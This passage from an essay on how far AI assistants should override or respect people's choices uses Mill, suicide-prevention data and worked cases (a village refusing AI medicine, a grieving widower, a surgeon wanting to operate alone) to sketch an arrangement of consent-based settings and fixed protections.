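The most serious worry is that an AI that could stop every attack could also stop every protest, so whoever controlled it could rule everyone else. It would also have to watch people to prevent attacks before they began. Suppose 500 people in a country of 50 million are planning an attack, and the AI identifies 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 495 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people. It would be safer to have the AI respond to attacks in progress and watch dangerous materials instead of people. Companies that make DNA to order already screen many orders for dangerous sequences.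 Some attacks would still succeed, which is a serious drawback if one of them could kill millions.

Rescue from sudden, irreversible harm is harder to justify, because the person in danger may not want it. Mill thought anyone may pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge might collapse and still wants to cross, Mill thought others should only warn him.

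A competent adult who refuses rescue is like the man who has heard the warning. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may know exactly what she is refusing. In many countries doctors must respect her decision even if she will die, so an AI that always overruled her would give her less control over her body than she has now. That objection seems right. Ruth shouldn't lose the protection just by choosing "no AI help". But she should be able to refuse a particular kind of rescue if she understands that she might die, and to change her mind at any time.

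The AI would still have to recognize a settled refusal. In 1978 Richard Seiden reported that of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is a strong reason to rescue people in a crisis first and talk to them afterwards, but an AI could misuse it to treat every refusal as a crisis. People would need to record settled refusals beforehand with a human witness, and those who hadn't might receive a rescue they didn't want.

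The last candidate is the ability to change one's setting. Mill argued that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his freedom, so a belief in freedom can't justify the sale. Similarly, nobody should be able to make an irreversible choice to hand their decisions to an AI or to refuse its help.

But this protection also takes away a choice for the person's own good. Someone who has been addicted to an AI's virtual worlds might want to lock herself out forever, because she knows she would use any way back. A long delay would help her less than a permanent lock. The rule would leave her worse off in order to protect other people from permanent commitments they come to hate, and it isn't obvious that this is fair to her.

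People can also lose this ability in practice even when they formally keep it. According to *Imposing AI* (2025), turning off an AI feature on Google Play isn't permanent. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the European Union plans to require platforms to let users turn these features off. A switch wouldn't be enough for Martin, though, because after fifteen years he would also need to relearn how to run his own life.

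### One possible arrangement

These answers could fit together as follows:

- Fixed protections cover dangers that people can't escape separately, attacks by others, sudden irreversible harm that the person hasn't knowingly refused, and the ability to change any setting.
- By default, an assistant helps only when someone asks, except in an emergency, where it presumes consent. It explains before it takes over a task the person is trying to learn.
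- Each person chooses a setting for each area of life, and the assistant asks the first time it matters.
- People can add a delay to their own changes, with exceptions for emergencies.
- At least once a year, they look at what has changed and decide whether to keep their settings.

Developers could build most of this into today's assistants, but some of the fixed protections would need a superintelligence or a government. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends something similar for private messages, where users would consent to each AI feature separately and renew that consent periodically.

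The default is cautious because Ruth can switch on more help in a minute, while regaining a lost skill may take her years. But caution shouldn't mean keeping AI away from learners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when the researchers took it away. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gain. With a default of no help, anyone who never changed the setting would have missed that gain.

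### A village that rejects AI medicine

Suppose 300 villagers agree to refuse any treatment in which an AI takes part. Under a system of individual choice, each adult can refuse only for herself, and she does so in private so that her neighbors can't choose for her. If she has a stroke and has knowingly refused rescue, the AI doesn't intervene, but it does help if she calls for it, whatever the village thinks.

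A contagious disease is different because it can spread to the next town. The town might tolerate 300 unvaccinated people among 30,000, but those 300 live together in one village, so an outbreak could still spread through it. The authorities could offer vaccines and isolate infectious people. It is less clear whether they could ever force a healthy villager to accept an AI-designed vaccine.

Under this arrangement, parents couldn't refuse rescue for a seven-year-old with meningitis, since she hasn't refused it herself and could die within a day. Suppose she has asthma instead. The village doctor treats it competently, but AI treatment would give her fewer attacks and somewhat healthier lungs at 40. The harm from going without AI treatment is neither sudden nor certain, and the arrangement has no rule on whether her parents may accept it for her.

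### A widower who asks for a little more each month

Tomas is 71 and has just lost his wife. He uses an assistant for 20 minutes a day, mostly to learn the recipes she used to cook. His use grows by a fifth each month. The first increase is only four minutes, but after a year he spends three hours a day with the assistant, much of it talking in the evening.

None of the fixed protections applies, and a delay doesn't help because Tomas never changes a setting and just asks for more help under the one he has. Only the review would show the increase, and only if it compared his current use with his use a year ago instead of last month. A yearly review would still come late. A review each time his use doubled would happen after about four months, though he might dislike having his assistant keep count.

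Tomas's daughter or doctor would be better suited to discuss his use of the assistant with him than the company that sells it. They could ask what he has stopped doing, and whether he would choose three hours a day if he were starting now. If the answer bothers him, he can set an evening limit with a one-day delay. If he says he is content, they should accept that. They can't tell from the arrangement whether the assistant is helping him through his grief or keeping him from finding new friends, and he may not know either.

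### A surgeon who wants to operate alone

Helen is a surgeon who doesn't want an AI to guide her hands. Suppose 3 in 100 of her patients have serious complications when she works alone and 2 in 100 when she has AI help. If she operates on 200 patients a year, her preference would harm about two more of them each year.

Helen's setting covers her own life but not her patient's body, which belongs to the patient. She may therefore operate alone on people who know these numbers and agree, but she has to use the AI in an emergency when the patient can't be asked. Even with a willing patient, an AI could watch silently and warn her if she was about to cut an artery. Helen would object that this isn't operating alone, but the protection is for the patient, so only the patient can refuse it.

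Other people may need surgeons like Helen if the AI ever fails, so they have a reason to want her to keep practicing. But her patients bear the risk, and most of them will get nothing in return. A hospital could limit her to operations where the AI makes little difference, but those may be too easy to keep her ready for the hard ones. The arrangement leaves open how many extra complications are worth accepting to preserve her skill. If operating alone became ten times as dangerous as operating with AI, she would probably run out of volunteers and have to practice on a simulator.
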